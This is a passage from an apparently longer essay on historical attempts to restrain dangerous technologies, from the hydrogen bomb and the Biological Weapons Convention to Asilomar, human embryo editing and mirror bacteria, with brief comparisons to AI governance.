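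Their opponents included Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the Atomic Energy Commission's five members. They thought the Soviets would build the bomb if they could, whatever America did, and that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that if the bomb was possible, they could delay it by only a few years. Recent events helped their case. Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, the Soviets had blockaded Berlin, and Mao's army had captured Peking early in 1949, as the physicist Herbert York notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

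On 31 January 1950, three senior officials met with Truman for about seven minutes and recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to one official's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and when the officials said yes, he replied that he had no choice.

Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had already been working on hydrogen bomb designs since 1948. Within a month of Truman's public announcement, the Soviet government ordered them to build one. In November 1952, the United States exploded its first full hydrogen device, which was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviets tested a smaller bomb, partly powered by fusion, in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

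Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for either a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, the hope of setting an example was mistaken. But this doesn't answer the argument that America could safely wait. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, but he might also have asked how much it would matter if they built it first. York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, came to think that the committee was right. In his view, America could have held back until it detected a Soviet test and then caught up fairly quickly. In the meantime it would have had plenty of atomic bombs, including a design tested in 1952 that was more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

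### "Technically sweet"

In the spring of 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 Oppenheimer had to defend his loyalty at a government hearing, partly because of his advice in 1949. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* printed a passage in which he agreed that the statement he had signed said the bomb should never be produced. But he also said the committee had told the Atomic Energy Commission that its opposition couldn't be unqualified and permanent.

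At this hearing he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He called the 1949 design a tortured thing, and thought the committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known what they knew by 1951.

People often quote the remark as a confession that scientists can't resist an interesting problem. That reading fits what Rotblat heard at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer was suspected of having obstructed the bomb, so he had reason to stress how readily he had accepted it. The new design also gave him a respectable reason to change his mind, because if Americans could find it, so could the Soviets. The design didn't answer the moral objection, since the bomb was as destructive as ever. When people give several reasons for restraint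 at once, as the committee had, it is hard to know which ones they rely on until one turns out to be false.

### What governments agreed to later

Governments eventually accepted some limits. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public alarm about testing grew. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviets resumed in 1961 and the Americans soon followed. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the air, under water and in space, where they could detect explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets would allow no more than three.

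A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but it has never come into force. The United States signed but did not ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries have still mostly behaved as if it applied. From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea is known to have carried out nuclear explosions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, has had a wider effect. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections. In return, they got help with nuclear power and a promise that the five existing nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. This was easier to agree on than the Baruch Plan because the strongest countries kept their bombs. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons.

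In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were then four, and there are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, which gave him a reason to sound alarmed, but many countries that could have built a bomb didn't. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil all gave up programmes or serious preparations. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only reason, since American protection and threats also persuaded some of these governments.

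Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia in the 1990s. Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it. But any government now asked to give up nuclear weapons will remember the invasions.

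The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and later treaties made deep cuts. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and about 12,000 by 2025. The last of these treaties, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia stopped allowing inspections, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. China, which had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was building more, had never agreed to a limit.

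## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use disease to attack people, animals or crops. No treaty required it to, and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. Twenty years earlier, Truman had felt he had no choice but to develop the hydrogen bomb once he heard the Russians could build one. Nixon's advisers knew the Russians could make biological weapons too, but most still recommended stopping.

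### Why the United States gave them up

The American programme dated from the Second World War and had its main laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By 1969 it was a political liability. Opponents of the Vietnam War objected to American use of tear gas and herbicides there, and in 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the Army tested nerve gas nearby. These were chemical weapons, but people usually talked about chemical and biological warfare as one thing. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) shows that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected more criticism.

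The U.S. State Department's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a secret paper from October 1969, since declassified, sets out the military reasoning. It describes biological weapons as cheap and extremely potent, but hard to control or predict, and too slow to be much use in retaliation. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union they would probably be redundant, since nuclear weapons would already be killing people on that scale. The staff thought that diseases meant only to disable people might help against a poorly defended enemy that could not escalate, but saw no significant advantage otherwise. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, favoured limiting research to defence.

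Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled that Nixon put it more bluntly when asked about keeping a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon told him that if anybody used germs on America, "we'll nuke 'em".

American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could cause casualties over very large areas, and this was a reason for concern. According to the staff paper, virtually any industrial nation could make them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, told his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser, that America was pioneering a cheap technology that other countries could copy. Many governments might then be able to threaten destruction that otherwise only a few great powers could cause. A country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to gain from such a weapon and a lot to lose if it spread.

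So the United States was better off without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. It faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and it could stop alone. The 1969 decision is a weak precedent for AI, because a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive in a war won't think it already has a substitute.

Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. His science adviser urged him to publicise it widely, and Wampler reports that the next day Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that the previous president, Lyndon Johnson, couldn't have achieved it.

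The renunciation had limits. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which records Nixon's orders, separates the chemical and biological programmes, and the United States kept its chemical weapons as a deterrent. Researchers could still study offensive uses of disease if developing defences required it. Nixon extended the ban to toxins, poisons produced by living things, in February 1970, and the military had destroyed its stocks by 1973. But Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had violated the order by keeping a small collection of biological agents and toxins, which shows that even a president who wanted to stop couldn't be sure his whole government had complied.

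### Promises without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons, but dropped that demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its official custodians.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers equipment for using them as weapons. Members must destroy any such weapons they have and must not help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war, although many countries had reserved the right to use them in retaliation if attacked with them.

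The treaty allows work on vaccines, other medicine and protection against attack. It sets no fixed limits on how much of anything a laboratory may hold, because legality depends on purpose. Two laboratories could therefore do similar work with the same equipment, and only one might be breaking the law.

The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union had long resisted letting foreign inspectors onto its territory, and negotiators dropped even a British plan for the UN to investigate alleged attacks. American officials also doubted that inspections would work, since a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine plant (agreements on AI face a similar difficulty). They had less reason to insist on inspections because the United States had already given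 up the weapons and they thought a country would gain little by cheating, though Soviet leaders thought the weapons were more effective.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. When it signed the treaty, it greatly expanded its programme instead of closing it. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some of them did, which made the disguise more convincing. The network's secret aims were to create forms of disease that existing medicine would struggle to treat and to keep factories ready to make weapons if war came.

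Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992. He said that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people at its height, and that military laboratories and other ministries brought the total to about 60,000. That is roughly half the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. His figures are one insider's estimate, but later historians have accepted that the programme was enormous.

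In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killing at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, while Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The Soviet explanation was plausible because infected meat does cause anthrax outbreaks. When Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, Meselson was among the scientists who found it believable.

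The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes. In 1993 they and American colleagues published findings on 42 of the victims, who had breathed in the anthrax rather than eaten it. Meselson, meanwhile, had taken a team to the city to interview families and work out where the victims had been in the daytime at the start of April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military laboratory. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Bad meat would not explain this pattern, and the team's paper, published in *Science* in 1994, convinced most scientists that the anthrax had come from the laboratory.

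By then Russia had admitted breaking the treaty. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and American and British leaders had pressed Moscow about it in private. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued and ordered it to end. He also said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. He had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, so he was in a good position to know.

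Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that there was ever an offensive programme. The US government says Russia still has one.

### Why the Soviets cheated

Many people in the programme apparently thought the Americans were cheating too. Alibek said his superiors told him Nixon's renunciation was a trick, and he believed them until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found disused buildings.

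Wampler gives several grounds for Soviet suspicion. In 1964 a retired general who had run the American programme said that spreading disease over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The United States continued secret defensive research after 1969, and news of the CIA's stock came out later. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. They can be only part of the explanation, because the Soviet government founded Biopreparat before the Senate hearings, so the news from Washington could have confirmed what Soviet planners believed but couldn't have led them to start.

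American intelligence may have helped to convince the Soviets that America was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to tell them so. If he is right, the FBI was spreading distrust that other parts of the US government needed to overcome.

The Soviet programme had other motives besides distrust. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, persuaded the leadership that the new genetics had military uses. This brought money and equipment to Soviet biology, which had fallen badly behind under Stalin, when the government suppressed genetics. Scientists who wanted to do modern biology therefore had a reason to support the programme whatever the Americans were doing. Soviet generals also saw more use for the weapons than American generals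 did, and under the treaty they had little reason to fear being caught.

It is hard to say which of these mattered most, since the key Soviet archives remain closed. If distrust was decisive, inspections might have saved the ban by showing Soviet visitors that the American plants were idle. If the Soviet leaders wanted the weapons anyway, inspections could only have made cheating harder. Either way, the lack of inspections hurt the United States, which truthfully said it had stopped but had no convincing way to prove it.

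### Attempts to add inspectors

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. According to Wampler, the George W. Bush administration said it doubted that the protocol could detect cheating and feared that visitors would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

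The first objection was serious, since a country could pass inspections at its declared sites and do the forbidden work elsewhere. But keeping defensive research secret also made it harder for other countries to trust the United States. That September journalists revealed American projects that some arms control experts thought came close to breaking the treaty. Weeks later someone mailed anthrax letters that killed five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, although a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove this.

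Without inspectors, false accusations are also hard to settle. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The laboratories were real, but they did public health work such as tracking disease. Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, and the Council voted the request down. Nobody had the standing to examine the sites and give a verdict that both sides would accept.

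Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States questioned whether any verification measures should be legally binding. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that countries were still divided over their right to refuse exports of biological materials and technology.

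The 93.5% is less impressive than it sounds because, on verification, the draft would mainly set up another working group to keep discussing it. Even so, an Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The current working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 with a message from UN secretary-general António Guterres, who pointed out that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

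The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what inspectors can add. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and an international organisation in The Hague checks them. Its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023. Chemical weapons are easier to count than biological ones because armies need them in large quantities. Inspectors have done less well against hidden stocks. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later found that Syrian forces had carried out further chemical attacks. Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over poisonings in 2018 and 2024, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists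 Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports.

### Did the ban work?

The case that the biological ban failed begins with the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, which ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for almost twenty years while it was a member. Other governments suspected this but couldn't prove it until defectors came forward and the regime changed. South Africa also ran a small secret programme while it was a member. Iraq had signed but not ratified the treaty when it built its weapons in the 1980s, and it admitted to them only after losing a war and undergoing four years of unusually intrusive UN inspections.

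The treaty now has 189 members. doc.surf's *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that no state says it has biological weapons, wants them, or thinks it legitimate to use them. By contrast, most of the nine nuclear powers openly defend keeping their weapons. Many people had feared that biological weapons would spread, and CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in preventing this.

It is hard to know how much the treaty restrained governments, because most may have left these weapons alone for the same military reasons that persuaded Nixon's advisers. But those reasons don't explain why the Soviet Union hid its programme. Hiding it gave up much of its possible value, since a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. The treaty made it damaging to admit to having the weapons, and it gave Yeltsin a promise to return to. It did much less to stop a government that wanted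 them badly and thought it could keep them secret.

The ban has therefore worked best for countries that had little use for the weapons, but the weapons could become more useful. The American staff paper of 1969 dismissed them partly because nobody could control or predict their effects. That argument might not persuade a state or terrorist group that learned how to do so. Guterres warned in his message that AI and advances in biotechnology are making it easier to get the means to develop such weapons, which could be more destructive than ever.

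## Genetic research: moratoriums from 1974 to mirror bacteria

Governments negotiated the ban on biological weapons, but biologists have also tried to restrain their own research. In 1974 they put off some of the first experiments in genetic engineering. Later they broadly agreed not to make babies from edited embryos, but one of them did so anyway. Since 2024 some have asked their colleagues not to build mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

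### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and he postponed the experiment.

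Two years later many more laboratories could try something similar, because Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a fairly easy way to join DNA from different sources and copy it in bacteria. Biologists call the result recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked scientists to think carefully before using DNA from animals, but didn't ask them to stop. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather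 than demonstrated" and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile experiments. The moratorium was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That claim can only cover research that other scientists could see, because the Soviet Union was then setting up its secret biological weapons network, partly to exploit the same new genetics.

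In open science, the biologists most likely to break the moratorium were ambitious ones who wanted to publish first, and no law prohibited the work. But they could get credit for a discovery only by announcing it, which would reveal that they had broken the moratorium. Journals could then refuse the paper, and funders could refuse the next grant. It also helped that few laboratories could do the work and that Cohen and Boyer, who were as well placed as anyone to race ahead, had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Most people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI weren't as well placed to race ahead in their field.

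The moratorium also lasted only about seven months, at a time when nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. But Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

### Asilomar and the official rules

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. Many of the scientists wanted to get back to work. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now argued for ending the moratorium. On the third evening, lawyers explained that a researcher whose experiment made somebody ill might face a ruinous lawsuit, which seems to have focused the scientists' attention. The next day nearly everyone agreed to resume most research, with precautions that matched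 the estimated risk.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out four grades of physical containment. For minimal risks, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. For high risks, they needed an isolated building with air locks, showers and treated exhaust air. Riskier experiments also called for biological containment, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. An escape of such bacteria should do little harm, so safety depends less on everybody being careful.

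The conference still ruled out copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of the country's biomedical research, turned this scheme into official guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar rules in several ways, and a university that ignored them could lose its grants. They didn't bind private companies, though the larger ones said they would comply. In 1977, Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend the guidelines but passed none.

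The limits didn't last long. In 1977 a group of experts concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* couldn't accidentally become a germ that causes epidemics. NIH scientists then did a version of the experiment people had worried about, putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review. By then most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

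When the rules were strict, they could determine who won a race. In 1978 a Harvard team wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which required the highest level of containment. The team flew to a military laboratory in England that met this requirement, worked there for weeks, and found that it had copied the rat insulin gene by mistake. Genentech and its partners built their insulin gene from chemicals, which was less strictly regulated, and were the first to put a human insulin gene into bacteria.

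Some researchers broke the rules. In 1977 researchers at Boyer's university used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it, and said they destroyed the results when they realised this. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's permission, and lost research grants as a result. Neither case led many others to do the same.

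The scientists did pause, and they resumed when the evidence turned out to be reassuring. Nobody knows whether they would have stayed out of a promising field for decades if the mice had fallen ill.

### Was Asilomar too narrow?

The organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium.

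Critics returned to this point on the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises an editorial in *Science* by Shobita Parthasarathy, who thinks the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take public concerns around the world seriously. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, argues in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society that Asilomar's lasting legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. He argues that this may win the public's acquiescence, which is not the same as giving the public a say in the decision. A harsher essay, the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, connects the rules that scientists wrote for themselves with the huge biotechnology business that followed.

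The scientists had an interest in the outcome, since they wanted to do the experiments and preferred their own rules to a law. But they could have said nothing in 1974, when hardly anyone outside the field knew there was a problem, and some suffered for speaking up. Watson came to regret signing the letter. Berg faced public outcry and threats of regulation, and Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes him as reluctant to answer when asked whether he was sorry. In 2008 he defended the meeting in *Nature*, arguing that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on rules early, because it would be too late once companies dominated a field.

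The narrow agenda also made it possible for the participants to reach agreement in four days. If they had tried to settle the ethics of redesigning humans, they might have left without any rules for the experiments researchers were about to do.

That doesn't address the complaint about who took part. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel, which included a nurse and an engineer, heard months of testimony and recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. So it was possible to involve ordinary people, and in this case they didn't panic.

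A 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar had a much wider agenda, including some of the subjects left out in 1975. Kosmehl (2025), in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, criticized its attitude as "Move fast, don't ask questions".

Scientists are well placed to say how to do an experiment safely, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should do it at all. The question of whether to do it is hard to avoid with human embryos. Baylis and Darnovsky, two long-standing critics of heritable editing, quote an editorial in *Nature* that called it "a question for society, not scientists".

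### He Jiankui

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool developed in 2012, lets researchers cut DNA at a place they choose. Edits to a patient's liver or blood end with that patient, but a child born from an edited embryo can pass the edits on to later generations.

An international summit in 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe enough and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Many countries had already banned it. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it.

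In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls faced new risks for very little benefit. He Jiankui's own data suggested that he hadn't reproduced the natural mutation he was imitating and that the edits varied from cell to cell. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019.

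He wanted to be first, and a Chinese court later found that he had acted for fame and profit and had used forged ethics papers. Several American scientists knew something of his plans beforehand. Some advised him not to go ahead, but none spoke out publicly. Chinese rules forbade the procedure but set no penalty, so the court convicted him of illegal medical practice. He got three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan.

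Like the biologists of 1974, He Jiankui could get credit for his work only by announcing it. This made him easy to catch, but only after the first gene-edited children had been born.

### Does one defection mean the norm failed?

People usually judge a norm, such as the one against murder, by how often it is broken and how others respond. By this standard, the norm against producing gene-edited babies has done quite well. Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned He after his announcement. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but the Russian health ministry called this premature and he didn't go ahead. Eight years after the twins' birth, nobody else is publicly known to have produced an edited baby.

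But this standard only makes sense when the damage from a single violation is limited. He Jiankui put three children at risk, and the edits to their genes could spread only slowly, through their descendants. If one violation could kill everybody, a norm that stopped 99 people out of 100 would have failed.

Experts who observe the norm may endanger it more than the man who broke it. Project Syndicate's *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* argues that the earlier consensus against heritable changes had already collapsed by 2020, because scientists and bioethicists had moved on to drawing up a roadmap for making them. Their message had changed from "don't" to "not yet". The organisers of the most recent international summit, in 2023, said that public debate was unfinished and that nobody had shown the technique to be safe. A norm that rests largely on safety concerns weakens as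 the technology becomes safer. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise all three summits, told Undark in *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) that the technology is "definitely getting there".

The technology is improving. In 2026 a team at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with a newer method, base editing, which changes DNA without cutting through both strands. The team called clinical use premature, and an outside engineer said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* that the work wasn't a breakthrough and didn't establish safety. An edit may still reach some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so it can't be sure about the rest.

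### Companies that want to go ahead

In 2025 three American startups were looking into editing embryos for use in pregnancies: Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

Editing embryos to prevent disease can't be much of a business, because most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disorder can already screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that, for 19 disorders caused by single genes, fewer than a dozen US births a year are to couples whose every embryo would be affected. Such couples are far more common in some other places, with perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. But IVF accounts for about 96,000 American births a year, and a company that could offer those parents a cleverer or taller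 child would have a very large market. Max Berry, a biotechnology founder, made this point openly at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, with a slide that called germline modification "only for enhancement".

Hurlbut expects that many parents in such a market would edit their children reluctantly, because other parents were doing it or to protect their children from discrimination. Suppose the parents of every child in a class pay to make their child five centimetres taller. The children stay in the same order of height, but all of them have taken the medical risk. This is another collective-action problem, and a law that binds everyone could be a relief to the parents it restrains.

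Other supporters want the genetic technology developed quickly because they fear AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the group that organised the Berkeley meeting, thinks AI will probably destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation could prevent it.

The main obstacle in the United States is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no such trial can legally begin without the agency's permission. Hurlbut says the rider has "held a line", but Congress has to renew it each year, and Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to change the rider.

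The rider also applies only in the United States. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that Preventive was considering working in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder talked about testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin Genomics, by contrast, says it will operate only in the United States and follow the rules there. Patents may still restrict a company that goes abroad, because the Broad Institute, which licenses several of the best editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes.

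Most experts still oppose any early use. In 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade, while Berry thought a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos in 12 to 24 months. Smith and Hunt (2026) argue in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* for waiting at least ten years, and Knoepfler (2026) calls for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. But the range of respectable opinion has widened. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* describes a 2026 debate at a bioethics institute in which Tie argued for going ahead now and a Harvard bioethicist also took the "pro" side.

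### Bacteria that don't exist yet

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of molecules in their opposite forms.

Biologists once found this goal attractive. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they might work as long-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria could produce them in bulk. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the enthusiasm faded when synthetic biologists discussed the idea with people in other fields. Immune systems and many of the organisms that keep bacteria in check recognise them largely by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might escape both and spread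 through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Two of them explain in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards making them. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had been trying to build a mirror cell but stopped. The group thought someone could make mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and said nobody should unless new evidence showed they wouldn't be dangerous.

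Restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than in any of the earlier cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts warned about them. Mirror bacteria don't exist and seem to offer few benefits that chemists couldn't get in other ways. A government that released them would endanger its own population. Creating them is fairly close to Grace's example of eating sand, which people avoid without a treaty.

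The remaining danger comes from people who disagree about the risk, or don't care. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. In future a laboratory might try for the scientific glory, or because it thought the warnings were exaggerated, and a terrorist might try because the bacteria would be dangerous. Funders are in the best position to prevent this, because the work would be long and expensive and would need many intermediate steps. But that advantage may not last. The UN's scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, warned in March 2026 that continued progress could lower the cost and widen "the range of actors" able to try. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since each additional laboratory able to make the bacteria makes it more likely that one of them will.

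So far, mirror life has prompted more statements than rules. At the 2025 Asilomar meeting, participants signed an appeal not to create it unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. A biosecurity expert told the magazine he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't immediately imposed a moratorium. The US National Academies held a workshop on mirror biology and published its proceedings in 2026.

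Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and opposes a broad moratorium on early research. An immunologist quoted by AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, thought the warning should have said more about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. Nobody can test these points directly without making mirror organisms, though experiments with individual mirror molecules can help.

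Zhu's objection concerns the early steps, and someone could accept it and still agree that nobody should build the bacterium. The hard part is deciding where research should stop. A ban on all mirror chemistry would block useful drug research and give many chemists a reason to resist. A ban on only the finished organism would let laboratories develop everything needed to make one, so anyone who wanted to build it would have little left to do. The line was easier to draw in the Berg letter, because the worrying experiments could be named and were already possible in 1974.

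Checking compliance would also be a problem. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. A good test would help if inspectors had a suspicious sample, but by then somebody would already have made the organism, and it might be too late to contain it.

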